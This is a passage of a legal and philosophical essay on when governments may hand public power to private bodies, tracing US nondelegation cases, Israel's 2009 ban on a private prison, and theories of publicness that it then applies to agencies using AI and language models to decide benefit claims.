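The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). It considered Amtrak's practical relationship with the government rather than its label, and held that Amtrak was a governmental entity. Congress and the president had created Amtrak, controlled its board, defined its mission, specified many of its daily operations and effectively set its budget. Under a narrower test from an earlier Amtrak case, *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), courts consider whether Congress created the corporation by statute, whether it did so to advance governmental objectives, and whether the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors. According to the Congressional Research Service, some courts still apply the *Lebron* test while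 others weigh a wider set of factors.

Although Amtrak had governmental status, the appeals court in Washington held in 2016, when the case returned to it, that the scheme violated due process because Amtrak had a commercial stake in the standards it was setting for other railroads. The court accepted the scheme in 2018 after removing a provision for binding arbitration, since the Federal Railroad Administration could then block any standard that Amtrak wanted. An agency's power to refuse again cured the conflict of interest, this time for a public body.

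### Approval "regardless of how freely given"

The most important recent ruling concerns a more routine task than setting wages. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for people on low incomes, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers pay for the fund and may pass the cost to their customers. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' total projected revenue to get a percentage called the "contribution factor". Each carrier pays that percentage of its own projected revenue, so at a factor of 25%, a carrier projecting $100 million owes $25 million.

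The Universal Service Administrative Company, a private non-profit owned by an association of carriers, supplies both numbers. It calculates the revenue figure by adding up the estimates that carriers submit. The expense figure takes more effort because the company must forecast what the subsidy programmes will cost, but FCC rules determine who is eligible, provide formulas for the subsidies and cap some of the spending. If a rule is unclear, the company must ask the FCC what it means.

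The company submits its expense forecast to the FCC at least 60 days before the quarter begins and its revenue figure at least 30 days before. The FCC can revise either. It then sets and publishes the contribution factor, which it can change within 14 days. If it takes no action in that time, its regulations treat the factor as "deemed approved".

In December 2021 the FCC proposed a factor of 25.2%. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, joined a carrier and several consumers in asking for 0%, arguing that the whole scheme was unconstitutional. The FCC took no action, and the 25.2% factor took effect. The challengers won in 2024 before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans. The court doubted that either Congress's grant of power to the FCC or the FCC's reliance on the company was constitutional. It declined to hold that either was unlawful alone, but held that the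 combination was.

Six Supreme Court justices disagreed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Writing for them, Justice Elena Kagan found an intelligible principle in the requirement that contributions be "sufficient" to support the programmes. The FCC had to raise enough to fund the programmes, but no more than they needed. The statute also defined whom the programmes should serve and what kinds of service they should fund.

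Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He regarded the contributions as a tax and would have required Congress to set a rate, or perhaps a cap. He also thought the statute's criteria were too loose to restrain the FCC, because he read them as allowing the agency to trade one off against another. He pointed out that the programmes' costs had nearly doubled since 1998, after adjusting for inflation. Kagan replied that each criterion was mandatory and that some of the programmes had barely started in 1998. She also argued that a numerical limit would be a poor safeguard, since Congress could set a very high cap and let the agency do as it liked below it.

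Kagan then applied the subordination test to the company. The FCC appoints its directors, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy. Anyone harmed by the company's actions can ask the FCC to review the matter afresh. The company makes recommendations on the contribution factor, and the FCC decides whether to use them.

The challengers had two answers, and argued first that the "deemed approved" rule let the company's figures take legal effect without real approval. Kagan replied that by the time the 14 days begin, the FCC has already reviewed the projections, set the factor and published it, so by staying silent it only passes up a last chance to revise its own decision.

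The challengers also argued that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the company's work. The Supreme Court held that the rate of revision did not matter, because the company's figures had no force until the FCC gave its "say-so, regardless of how freely given". One reason the rate did not matter was that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret. The FCC might be paying no attention, or its rules might leave the company so little discretion that there was seldom anything to correct. Disagreements might also be settled before submission, since former commissioners told the Court that the company first shared its projections informally.

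Those explanations are plausible for a forecast of subsidy costs but less convincing for work that requires judgment. Suppose a private medical board recommends ending disability benefits for four hundred people, and the commissioner approves every recommendation in one afternoon. The board's task is broader than the company's was, and no formula produces its answers. Still, Kagan's sentence contains no exception for such a case, and she drew support from *Adkins*, where the boards proposed prices and had plenty of room for judgment. A challenger could point out that the company made no policy, but would have to explain why that matters if the agency's approval is what makes the arrangement lawful.

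The constitutional rule is therefore weaker than the contracting policy. OFPP's letter bars contractors from work that effectively pre-empts an official's decision, even if the official keeps the formal power to refuse. Under *Consumers' Research*, that formal power appears to be enough, at least where the official actually approves. Signing without making a decision is a different problem, which a court confronted in 2026 in a case about humanities grants that officials had cancelled with the help of ChatGPT.

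The Court also rejected the Fifth Circuit's combination theory. The public nondelegation doctrine stops an agency from legislating, and the private doctrine stops private bodies from governing. A scheme that violates neither doctrine does not become unlawful because it comes close to violating both. Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately that delegations to independent agencies raise substantial constitutional questions, because the president does not control those agencies as he controls others.

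### Who is in charge of horse racing

Three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court sent a harder set of cases, about horse racing, back to the lower courts. More than 400 thoroughbreds died of racing injuries in the United States in 2019, according to SCOTUSblog. Congress responded with the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, which made a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, responsible for doping control and racetrack safety nationwide. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the corporation. Congress borrowed the model from the securities industry, where a private body has long policed stockbrokers under federal supervision.

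The first round of litigation was about the Authority's power to make rules. Under the original act, the Authority proposed rules and the FTC had to approve any that were consistent with the statute; it could not change a rule because it disagreed with the policy. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that this left the Authority with the real power. Congress amended the act within weeks so that the FTC could abrogate, add to and modify the Authority's rules. That brought the scheme close to the one in *Adkins*, and the Fifth Circuit later accepted that the amendment had cured the defect.

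The courts are still divided over enforcement. The Authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue in federal court to stop violations or enforce its sanctions. A person it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within an agency, and then potentially to the FTC. But the penalty takes effect as soon as the Authority decides, unless the judge or the FTC chooses to pause it during the appeal. A trainer whom the Authority suspends in April could therefore miss the season even if the FTC overturns the suspension in the autumn.

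The Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions in 2024 and did so again in June 2026, after reconsidering the case in light of *Consumers' Research*. It found that the Authority was in charge of enforcement. The court considered investigating, searching, punishing and suing to be "quintessentially executive functions", and the act did not require the Authority to get the FTC's approval before doing any of them. The FTC also could not overrule a decision to investigate or bring charges. The court thought "tail-end" review came too late, partly because someone under investigation might settle to avoid a worse outcome, and the FTC would then never see the case.

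The Sixth Circuit upheld the act in 2023, reasoning that a private entity may help a federal agency that "retains authority over the implementation of federal law" (quoted in Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*). It upheld the act again in December 2025. Its opinion in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* relied on the Supreme Court's finding that the FCC had kept final "decision-making authority". The Sixth Circuit concluded that the FTC had kept it too, because the Authority could not impose a sanction without oversight.

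The two circuits disagree partly about what the challengers had to prove. The challengers had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a statute in all its applications and not just in one person's case. The Sixth Circuit required them to show that there were no circumstances in which the act would be valid. It reasoned that there were some, because the FTC could use its rulemaking power to constrain the Authority's investigations, give suspects more procedural rights, or require the Authority to ask permission before bringing any enforcement action. On this reasoning, a supervisor's unused powers count in favour of the scheme. The Fifth Circuit looked instead at what the act itself required, and the federal government argues that the court read the FTC's powers too narrowly.

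*Consumers' Research* does not settle the question for either court. The Supreme Court's key sentence favors the Fifth Circuit, because the Authority's penalties take effect without the FTC's approval. The Sixth Circuit can reply that Kagan counted the FCC's power to review the company's actions afterwards as evidence of subordination. But that power was one of several controls. The FCC also appoints the company's directors, while the FTC does not appoint the Authority's. Kagan was also describing an advisory body, so she did not have to decide how much supervision a private prosecutor needs.

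The appeals court in Washington took a middle position in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), a case about a private regulator's attempt to expel a brokerage from the securities industry. Expulsion would have destroyed the firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. The court let the disciplinary proceedings continue but barred the regulator from enforcing an expulsion until the commission had reviewed it or the time for seeking review had passed. Under this approach, the timing of review depends on whether the agency could still undo the harm. A fine can be repaid, but a long suspension from racing is harder to undo, much like expulsion.

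### The petitions, and the missing appointments

Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to settle the dispute. Oklahoma and the other challengers who lost in the Sixth Circuit petitioned in May 2026, led by Oklahoma's attorney general (Drummond, West and colleagues, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The federal government, which lost in the Fifth Circuit, petitioned that summer, arguing that the Fifth Circuit had misapplied the private nondelegation doctrine and ignored the limits on facial challenges. Both petitions were pending when the Congressional Research Service wrote on 8 September. A few days later, Supreme Court Report, a website that forecasts which cases the justices will take, estimated a 62% chance that they would take the government's case, compared with about 4% for an ordinary paid petition.

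In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) give the government's version of the question, in which the Authority proposes rules and assists the FTC. Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas racing company, instead describes the Authority in a separate petition as holding exclusive national power to make rules, investigate, prosecute and adjudicate.

In its petition, Gulf Coast raises a different constitutional limit, the Appointments Clause. Under it, anyone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant federal authority is an officer of the United States. The president must nominate officers and the Senate must confirm them, but Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking ones. Nobody appointed the Authority's directors in any of these ways. Its founders incorporated it under Delaware law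 only weeks before the act passed, and Gulf Coast asks whether that incorporation was enough to exempt the directors from the clause.

The Fifth Circuit applied the *Lebron* test and found that the Authority was private, because Congress had not created it and the government did not appoint its board. Oddly, the less control the government has over such a body, the more easily it avoids the Appointments Clause, even though weak control is exactly what the private nondelegation doctrine condemns. Reason Foundation's brief in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* argues that the courts are asking the wrong question, because directors who exercise significant authority under federal law on a continuing basis are officers, whatever the legal form of the body they run.

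The two claims would lead to different remedies. If the problem is the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can keep the directors and give the FTC more control over enforcement. If the problem is the Appointments Clause, closer supervision may not be enough, and the government may have to appoint the people who exercise the power. Supreme Court Report listed Gulf Coast's petition as pending in mid-September and gave it a 28% chance. In December, Berry (2026) argued in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the Authority's directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers.

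### Whether there is a private doctrine at all

Some lawyers think the courts are applying a private nondelegation doctrine that does not exist. Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* that the ordinary intelligible-principle test applies whether the recipient of a power is public or private. He accepts that private recipients raise real concerns, but thinks due process and the Appointments Clause already deal with them. He also cites the article in a brief on the racing litigation, which he posted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

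The old cases give this argument considerable support. *Carter Coal* used the language of delegation but rested on due process. *Adkins* established that a subordinate board is lawful, which does not prove that an unsupervised one is unlawful. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Taylor* (1908), the Court upheld a statute that let a private railway association choose the standard height of the couplings on freight wagons. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, had to announce the association's choice and could not reject it. That looks very much like a private body making binding law, though it concerned a single technical measurement that the whole industry needed to agree on.

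Alito gave the opposing view in the 2015 Amtrak case. Article I vests legislative power in Congress, and Article II vests executive power in the president. An agency that makes rules can at least claim to be exercising executive power, but Alito wrote that for a private body there is "not even a fig leaf of constitutional justification". On this view, the doctrine follows from the structure of the Constitution and would forbid unsupervised private power even if nobody's liberty or property were at stake.

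*Consumers' Research* did not settle where the private nondelegation doctrine comes from, because the Court upheld the FCC's scheme and did not have to decide. Kagan wrote that a law violates the doctrine when it allows non-governmental entities to govern, which assumes the doctrine exists. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but wrote separately that she was sceptical it existed as an independent rule. The Court has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1936.

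The source of the rule affects its reach. If it comes from due process, a challenger needs a threatened interest in liberty or property, and delegation to a body with a stake in the outcome is much more vulnerable to challenge than delegation to a neutral one. Under Alito's account, even a disinterested private body would be disqualified, because it holds none of the offices to which the Constitution gives power. The source of the rule would also matter to anyone who tried to apply the doctrine to software.

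### What the supervising agency has to do

For now, the legal requirements for an agency that relies on a private body depend on which court reviews the arrangement and what the private body does.

| Test | What the agency must be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Adkins* | Approve, reject or change the private body's proposals | Before they take effect |
| *Consumers' Research* | Withhold approval, though it may approve everything it receives | Before the recommendations take effect |
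| Sixth Circuit | Review sanctions, with power to tighten its control by rule | Review may follow the sanction |
| Fifth Circuit | Control investigations and charges as well as final penalties | Early enough to stop the private body from acting |
| *Alpine Securities* | Review a sanction that would destroy a business | Before the sanction takes effect |

These tests can give different results for the private medical board. If the board only recommends, and the commissioner must approve each termination before payments stop, the arrangement should pass every test. If the board's own letter stops the payments and the commissioner hears appeals, the Fifth Circuit would probably find that the board was in charge. The Sixth Circuit might uphold the arrangement, especially on a facial challenge, if the commissioner could have made a rule requiring earlier approval. A claimant would cite *Alpine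 Securities* to argue that months without income can do harm that back payments will not repair.

Satisfying the strictest of these courts would mean moving the commissioner's approval to an earlier stage, but it would not necessarily mean that anyone in the commissioner's office read the medical reports. The Fifth Circuit objected that the FTC lacked the power to intervene, and an agency can hold such a power for years without using it. The Appointments Clause would not ensure that anyone read the reports either. It governs how officers are appointed, and a properly appointed officer can still approve four hundred files in an afternoon without reading them.

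## Israel's private prison ruling and the argument that some acts belong to officials

The American cases on private bodies depend mainly on how much control the supervising agency keeps. In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law that privatized a prison, even though the state had kept extensive powers to supervise it. French and German constitutional law also limits the public power that private bodies may hold, but the Israeli judges said unusually plainly that who exercises a power can matter even if it makes no difference to how people are treated. Philosophers have since developed that idea and applied it to AI.

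### One prison near Beersheba

In March 2004 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, allowed a private company to build and run one prison for up to 800 inmates. The government was short of prison places and expected to save 20–25% over a similar state prison. It described the scheme as a pilot based on the English model, with tighter supervision.

The company's governor could isolate an inmate for up to 48 hours, order strip searches and urine tests, approve reasonable force during a search, and stop an inmate from seeing a particular lawyer. The governor could also make recommendations to the parole board, which could affect how long an inmate stayed in prison. The state kept the power to try disciplinary offences and to extend isolation. State inspectors would work in the prison, inmates could petition a court, and the state could take the prison back if the company broke its terms.

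A college's human rights division and a retired senior prison officer challenged the law, and a serving prisoner later joined them. In March 2009, about three months before the prison was due to be ready, the court ordered the state not to open it. The judges struck down the whole amendment that November by eight votes to one, as JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court bans for-profit prisons* (2009) reported. The chairman of one of the companies behind the project said they had invested 235 million shekels and were considering suing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court prohibits privately run prison*. Shamir, in *Privatization*, a critical study of the ruling, notes that the ruling was the first in which the court limited the government's wide-ranging privatisation policy, and that the public largely supported it.

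### Why the majority did not need proof of worse treatment

In *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), the challengers argued before the Israeli Supreme Court that a company would treat prisoners worse than the state did, and that the transfer of power violated prisoners' rights regardless of how the company behaved. In the main opinion, President Dorit Beinisch found the fear of worse treatment reasonable but unproven, because the evidence from other countries was ambiguous and their laws gave companies different powers. She therefore decided the case on the second argument.

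Beinisch based her argument on the right to personal liberty in Israel's Basic Law: Human Dignity and Liberty, which has constitutional force. A judge passes the sentence, but the people who run the prison restrict the inmate's liberty every day of it. A democracy can justify that restriction only if it serves an essential public interest, so Beinisch concluded that it matters whether the jailer acts mainly for that interest or for a private one. A company acts first for profit, which in her view has nothing to do with the purposes of a sentence. Giving a company the power to imprison therefore violates the inmate's liberty separately from the imprisonment itself. If two people served the same term in identical conditions, the one in the private prison would suffer the greater violation.

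The majority also held that the law violated human dignity because it made inmates a means for a company to make money. Justice Asher Grunis reserved judgment on that point. Israeli law allows some violations of basic rights if they are proportionate, but the majority found that the expected savings did not justify this one. Justice Ayala Procaccia agreed with the result but put more weight on the state's role as the people's representative. In her view, the moral authority to punish depends on state bodies exercising it.

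The company had argued that it would only assist the Israel Prison Service. The court disagreed, because guards have to make quick decisions in unexpected situations and a supervisor can usually review them only afterwards. American courts face the same timing problem with the horse-racing authority's penalties. The Israeli court did not rule on other private holders of public power, such as private lawyers who prosecute criminal cases and staff at for-profit psychiatric institutions, but it observed that those functions were less closely tied to sovereignty and less harmful to rights than running a prison.

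The challengers also made a structural argument that the government could not give up its prisons, because another Basic Law makes it "the executive branch of the state". The court did not need to decide that question, so its ruling protects inmates' rights and does not establish a general rule about who may hold executive power. The ruling would therefore be of limited use to someone like Eldridge, who lost only money, because the Israeli judges relied heavily on how severe a restriction imprisonment is.

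Justice Edmond Levy dissented. He thought the state had exchanged its powers for supervisory ones, and that this did not obviously conflict with its constitutional role. He also thought the court should see how the prison worked before deciding whether it violated anyone's rights.

Others have criticised the majority for relying on claims it declined to prove. Medina, in *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, calls its analysis "profoundly non-empirical" and says it is based on assumptions about how profit-making organisations behave. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, points out that a public guard may care only about the salary, while a private company may be run by former prison officials who want to do the job well. These objections seriously weaken the argument about profit, which depends on facts about people's motives.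 They weaken Procaccia's argument less, because it concerns whom the jailer represents.

### Acting in the public's name

Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, two Israeli legal scholars, have tried to explain why representation matters. If a shopkeeper catches a thief and locks him in a cellar for as long as a court would have imprisoned him, the thief loses the same amount of liberty, but the community has not condemned his crime. Dorfman and Harel believe that punishment is partly an act of condemnation, and that only the community the offender wronged can condemn him in this way. They call punishment an "inherently public good". Their other main example is a war that a state fights for its own legitimate interests, such as self-defence.

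Dorfman and Harel argue in *The Case Against Privatization* that even if the state hired the shopkeeper and wrote out detailed instructions, the shopkeeper could conform to the state's order without executing it. They distinguish two ways of being faithful to a task. An agent who uses their own judgment about what the task requires may do it very well, but the act is the agent's own. If the agent instead defers to the community's view of what the task requires, the act belongs to the community.

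No official can ask the community about every decision, and instructions always leave gaps. Dorfman and Harel therefore require the officials who fill those gaps to belong to a shared practice in which they work out together what is in the public interest. They also require that practice to stay open to guidance and intervention by politicians. A prison company fails this second requirement because its contract lets it decide some matters as it likes, and it can hold the state to that contract, so its governor's choices on those matters belong to the company.

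*Against Privatization as Such* (Dorfman and Harel, 2015) makes a weaker claim about ordinary services such as trains and forestry. A private company may legitimately run these, but if the state privatizes enough of them, citizens lose their sense of shared responsibility for what is done. A study of any one service would miss this loss.

Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion in *The Privatized State* (2020). She starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that people are free only if no other individual's will determines their rights and duties. They need a public authority to settle those rights, and Cordelli argues that it must be democratic. But democratic laws leave discretion to the officials who apply them. If an official decided Eldridge's case by personal preference, Eldridge would again be subject to one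 person's will.

In Cordelli's account, someone acts in the public's name only if four conditions hold:

- The public has validly authorised them to do the act.
- They do it intentionally.
- They do not act for reasons that their role excludes.
- The act falls within the area that the public authorised, on a reasonable interpretation.

Public officials can meet these conditions because their offices train them to set private purposes aside. Cordelli thinks companies often cannot, because they are free to pursue their own purposes.

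Her argument covers more decisions than Dorfman and Harel's strict ban. It applies whenever someone with discretion changes a citizen's rights or duties, which would include ending a disability benefit. For their ban to apply, Dorfman and Harel would have to show that deciding on benefits is an inherently public good, and such decisions express condemnation much less clearly than punishment does.

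Cordelli also argues that contracts do cumulative harm. A government that stops doing a job gradually loses the ability to do it, then the ability to supervise those who do, and eventually hires contractors to watch other contractors. Each contract may be harmless on its own, but beyond some threshold the public has given up governing itself, and any further contract may be wrong whatever the work is. GAO had a similar worry about US agencies. This part of Cordelli's case depends on evidence about what outsourcing does to governments, so it could be true of some governments and not others.

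### Results, contracts and independent agencies

Many people would reply that prisoners care how their jailers treat them, and that the state should hire whoever treats them best. Anyone who thinks prison exists only to deter crime will also doubt that it matters who delivers the punishment. Cordelli herself raises a version of this objection, that Dorfman and Harel's argument does not work for people who see punishment as rehabilitation or retribution. The philosopher Joseph Heath has a different objection to sweeping arguments of this kind. In *Debating privatization*, he says that some privatisations were good, some were bad and many were in between, so reasonable people should judge them individually.

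In their 2024 book *Reclaiming the Public*, Dorfman and Harel answer that a comparison of results can never give a lasting reason to have public institutions. If officials govern only because they currently perform best, the next study may show that a company or an AI system performs better. Dorfman and Harel think people are unfree when others make the laws for them, even if the laws are good. They acknowledge that some theorists would happily accept case-by-case comparison, and they rest their own view on a "deeply held intuition" that public institutions can be valuable in themselves, which leaves little to persuade readers who don't share it.

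Volokh's best objection is that if the problem is companies' ability to refuse political direction, the state can write contracts that let officials intervene at any time and cancel without paying damages. Dorfman and Harel accept that a company's employees could in principle count as public officials under such terms, but they call this "fantastic" because the company would have to abandon its own purposes. Volokh replies that companies routinely agree to inconvenient terms if they are paid enough. If he is right, Dorfman and Harel have described the conditions a contractor must meet but haven't shown that no contractor can meet them.

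Independent agencies are another difficulty for Dorfman and Harel, who argue that officials are public because they are open to politicians' instructions. They accept that a legislature may shield some officials, such as an election commission, from those instructions. They answer that the commission holds a mandate that the public can withdraw, while a contractor has a right against the public. Volokh doubts that this makes much practical difference, because the legislature may have to amend a statute to redirect an independent agency but can let a contract expire. Volokh also raises the example of juries, whose members are private citizens using their own judgment and whom no politician may instruct. Dorfman and Harel need some further account of why juries are legitimate.

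American courts have dealt with private prisons without any such theory. They treat running a prison as a public function, so inmates have the same constitutional rights whether their guards work for the state or for a company. In *Pischke v. Litscher* (1999), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a prisoner has a legal interest in how his keeper behaves but not in who the keeper is. Remedies can differ, though. Federal inmates cannot sue a private prison company for damages directly under the Constitution. Volokh explains that the Supreme Court ruled this way because state law already lets them sue for injuries.

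Dorfman and Harel would say that equal rights inside the prison do not settle whether the company can punish in the public's name. American law sometimes restricts who may exercise government power, as *Carter Coal* and the Appointments Clause show. But a prisoner who relied on the Israeli court's reasoning in an American court would probably lose, and so would someone who objected to an AI jailer only because it was not a person.

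### From private companies to AI

Dorfman and Harel apply their theory to software in the last chapter of their book, where they credit an unpublished paper by Harel, Noam Kolt and Gadi Perl, "Automation as Privatization." They argue that a government that relies heavily on AI distances the public from its decisions, much as one that relies on contractors does.

In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue that a decision is public only if people can debate it openly. They set three conditions: transparency, challengeability, and "particitability", which concerns the public's ability to take part. They argue that AI systems often fail these conditions for structural reasons that improvements in the technology will not remove.

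That last claim is the hardest to defend. An agency could publish a simple scoring formula, invite comments on it, and let claimants contest each number. The public might find the formula easier to debate than the unwritten habits of a thousand caseworkers. The claim is more convincing for a model that learned its criteria from past files, because there may be no stated standard to debate. But researchers may learn to extract a standard from such a model, and people cannot always explain their own decisions. None of the three conditions requires a human decision-maker, so if a system met all three, Dorfman and Harel would have to rely on their older argument about officials and deference.

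### When the state owns the system

Much of the case against the prison company would not apply if the Social Security Administration let its own AI model end disability benefits. The model would not profit from ending benefits or have a contract to enforce against the state, and the agency would be fully responsible for the model's decisions. Officials could change its instructions or switch it off the same day, which is more control than they have over most contractors and over any independent commission.

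Dorfman and Harel's requirement of a shared practice is still a problem. If the statute does not settle whether someone with Eldridge's medical reports can work, an official is supposed to decide using a view of the public interest that officials have developed together. The model instead uses patterns it found in earlier cases. The agency might answer that the model carries out its staff's shared view, since they chose those cases, tested the results and set the threshold for ending a benefit. That answer is good if the staff can state and defend the standard the model applies, but poor if they know only that its decisions usually match those of past officials. The objection has almost no force if the statute ends payments at a fixed age, because officials then have no question of public interest to settle.

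Open Legal Blog Archive's *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) summarises an article that also examines the state's own decisions. The article argues that public administrations help to build democracy only to the extent that they keep a quality of "publicness". It asks how far machine learning compromises that quality, a question that ownership of the software does not settle.

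Cordelli developed her conditions to criticise companies, but they are even harder for a state-run model to meet. They require whoever acts in the public's name to act intentionally and for suitable reasons. If a model has no intentions, public ownership does not give it any, so an official would have to adopt the decision as their own. An official who approves four hundred terminations without reading them intends to approve the batch but has no reason for ending Eldridge's benefit in particular. Nominal sign-off therefore seems to fail Cordelli's test, even though the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Consumers' Research* suggests it can satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine.

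Her argument about lost capacity also applies no matter who owns the system. If a model decided every case for ten years, the agency might have nobody left with enough experience to notice bad decisions.

The 2009 ruling itself gives less support to a ban on state-run AI. Beinisch objected that the state would no longer bear full responsibility for imprisonment and that the company would be pursuing profit. Neither objection applies to a prison service using its own software. Procaccia's reasoning is more useful to a challenger, who could argue that a program is not an organ of the state. The prison service would reply that the service is the organ and the program is its equipment. The ruling would apply more strongly to a company that used AI to run a prison, since the company would still be pursuing profit.

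### A city's invented circular

In March 2026 the same court considered a public authority's use of AI. A father had asked the city of Ramat Gan to transport his disabled son from the father's home to school. law.co.il's *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (2026) reports that the city based its refusal on an education ministry circular that an AI system had made up. The city's court filings also had serious flaws caused by unchecked AI use. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, only legal costs were in dispute, and the judges ordered the city to pay 30,000 shekels.

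Justice Noam Sohlberg wrote the opinion in the Israeli Supreme Court's *Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026), and the two other judges agreed. He reasoned that a lawyer or judge will probably notice a false citation in a court case, but a parent who receives an official letter full of legal references usually cannot. People with the least knowledge and money are therefore the most likely to accept a wrong decision. Sohlberg considered a decision that blindly follows an AI system to be arbitrary, because in essence nobody has exercised discretion. Officials may use AI to help draft a decision, but they must check both the outcome and the reasons.

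Sohlberg imposed this requirement because AI systems still invent things. He expressly left open whether authorities could decide without any human involvement once the systems became more reliable than human professionals. In 2009, by contrast, the court would have struck down the private prison statute even with proof that the company would treat inmates just as well. The rulings are compatible, since the first found that a statute violated constitutional rights and the second applied the ordinary duties of a public authority. But the 2026 reasoning might stop supporting a human requirement as AI improves, so someone who wanted Israeli courts to reserve benefits decisions for humans permanently would have to extend the prison ruling well beyond prisons.

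law.co.il describes transparency about the use of AI as one of the duties the court imposed. Sohlberg was more tentative. He noted that Israeli law did not yet require authorities to disclose that they had used AI, said there might well be good reason to require it in some contexts, and presented his remarks as thoughts about the future. He was firmer about remedies. Since most people will never discover that an AI system produced the reasons in their letter, few of these decisions will reach a court, and authorities may see little risk in being careless. Sohlberg therefore wanted judges to review unchecked uses of AI more strictly and, as a rule, to be ready to grant substantial remedies.

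## Whether an AI system is a delegate or a tool

Justice Sohlberg treated the AI system in Ramat Gan as something the city had used badly, and did not ask whether the city had transferred its power to the system. American delegation law depends on that question, because the nondelegation doctrines and the limits on subdelegation restrict transfers of power, and a transfer needs a recipient. If the program that ends Eldridge's benefit counts as a recipient, a court can ask whether Congress allowed the transfer. If the program is equipment, the agency has transferred nothing, and whoever used the program made the decision.

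### The argument that machine learning already fits

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) makes the best-known case for treating an AI system as a tool. It discusses machine-learning systems, which make predictions from patterns they find in past data. An agency might use one to decide benefit claims or, more ambitiously, to choose the content of a regulation.

Such a system needs an objective function, a formula that scores possible results so the system can search for the best one. A disability agency could tell its system to minimise 5W + P, where W is the number of people it wrongly cuts off and P is the number it wrongly keeps paying. Choosing 5 means judging that wrongly cutting someone off is five times as bad as wrongly continuing to pay them.

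Coglianese and Lehr argue that a formula like this satisfies the public nondelegation doctrine. Courts have upheld statutes that told agencies little more than to act in the "public interest", so a goal precise enough for a computer must be intelligible too. They assume that Congress has knowingly authorised the agency to use machine learning and given it a goal. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, had called this kind of arrangement "cyberdelegation".

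The private nondelegation doctrine looks like a bigger obstacle, since a machine is even further from public office than a trade association. In The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, a short version of the article, Coglianese and Lehr accept that the ban on private lawmaking would presumably limit delegations to machines as well. But they think courts objected to private delegates' self-interest, which an algorithm lacks. Officials also keep control, because they can reject a result, change the specification or switch the system off. Similar control saved the second coal statute in *Adkins*.

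Coglianese and Lehr also argue that an algorithm may not be a delegate. The FCC limits how many radio stations a company may own in a local market, and it relied on a private company, Arbitron, to measure those markets. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia found no improper delegation, because Arbitron only measured the markets and the FCC still decided whether a combination of stations served the public interest. Food regulators likewise delegate nothing to a thermometer when they use one to decide how cold fish must be kept. Coglianese and Lehr consider machine learning the same kind of tool, even if an algorithm picks the best rule from a list and the agency issues that rule immediately.

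The comparison with Arbitron is weakest when an algorithm picks the rule. Arbitron supplied a number and the FCC made the choice, but the algorithm does both. Coglianese and Lehr would answer that officials made the real choice earlier, when they supplied the options and the goal. That is persuasive if the formula for the goal includes everything the officials should have considered, but a formula that counts only wrongful terminations and wrongful payments omits, for example, how long people wait for an answer.

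Who wrote the formula also matters, because the intelligible principle has to come from Congress. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an agency can rescue a statute that lacks one by limiting its own power. An objective function written by agency staff or a contractor may show that the agency followed Congress's instructions, but it cannot supply instructions that Congress never gave.

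### The limits they conceded

Coglianese and Lehr did not claim that every use would be lawful. They thought algorithms could not write regulations from scratch, so people would have to specify the targets, commands and consequences of each possible rule. They also doubted that algorithms could choose rules in very complex fields. A hospital can simulate ways of moving infectious patients because it knows roughly how the disease spreads, but a financial regulator may not understand its market well enough to build a realistic simulation.

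Coglianese and Lehr conceded that officials may be unable to watch a very fast system as it works. They thought it would usually be enough that officials could disable or modify the system afterwards, but allowed that some situations might call for more. They also recognised that judges might be especially averse to rules made by algorithm, and that Congress could prohibit agencies from subdelegating to machines.

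One of Coglianese and Lehr's arguments relied on a form of judicial deference that the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Most statutes give a power to "the Secretary" or "the Administrator" without mentioning software, so an agency that automates a decision has to read the statute as allowing it. In 2017 courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and Coglianese and Lehr found it hard to see how a decision to use machine learning could be unreasonable enough to lose in court, though they warned that this deference might not last. Judges now decide for themselves whether a statute that names an official allows a machine to make the decision.

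### Language models and the missing formula

Agencies now also use language models, which take instructions in ordinary words, and agents built on them, which carry out a series of steps such as searching files and sending messages. The 2017 argument applies less well to these systems.

A language model's developer uses objective functions to train it, first rewarding the model for predicting text and later for producing answers that human raters or automated graders score highly. None of these functions measures whether Eldridge can work. The agency instead writes an instruction, perhaps telling the model to decide whether a claimant is still disabled under the attached rules. How the model applies that instruction depends on training that the agency did not design.

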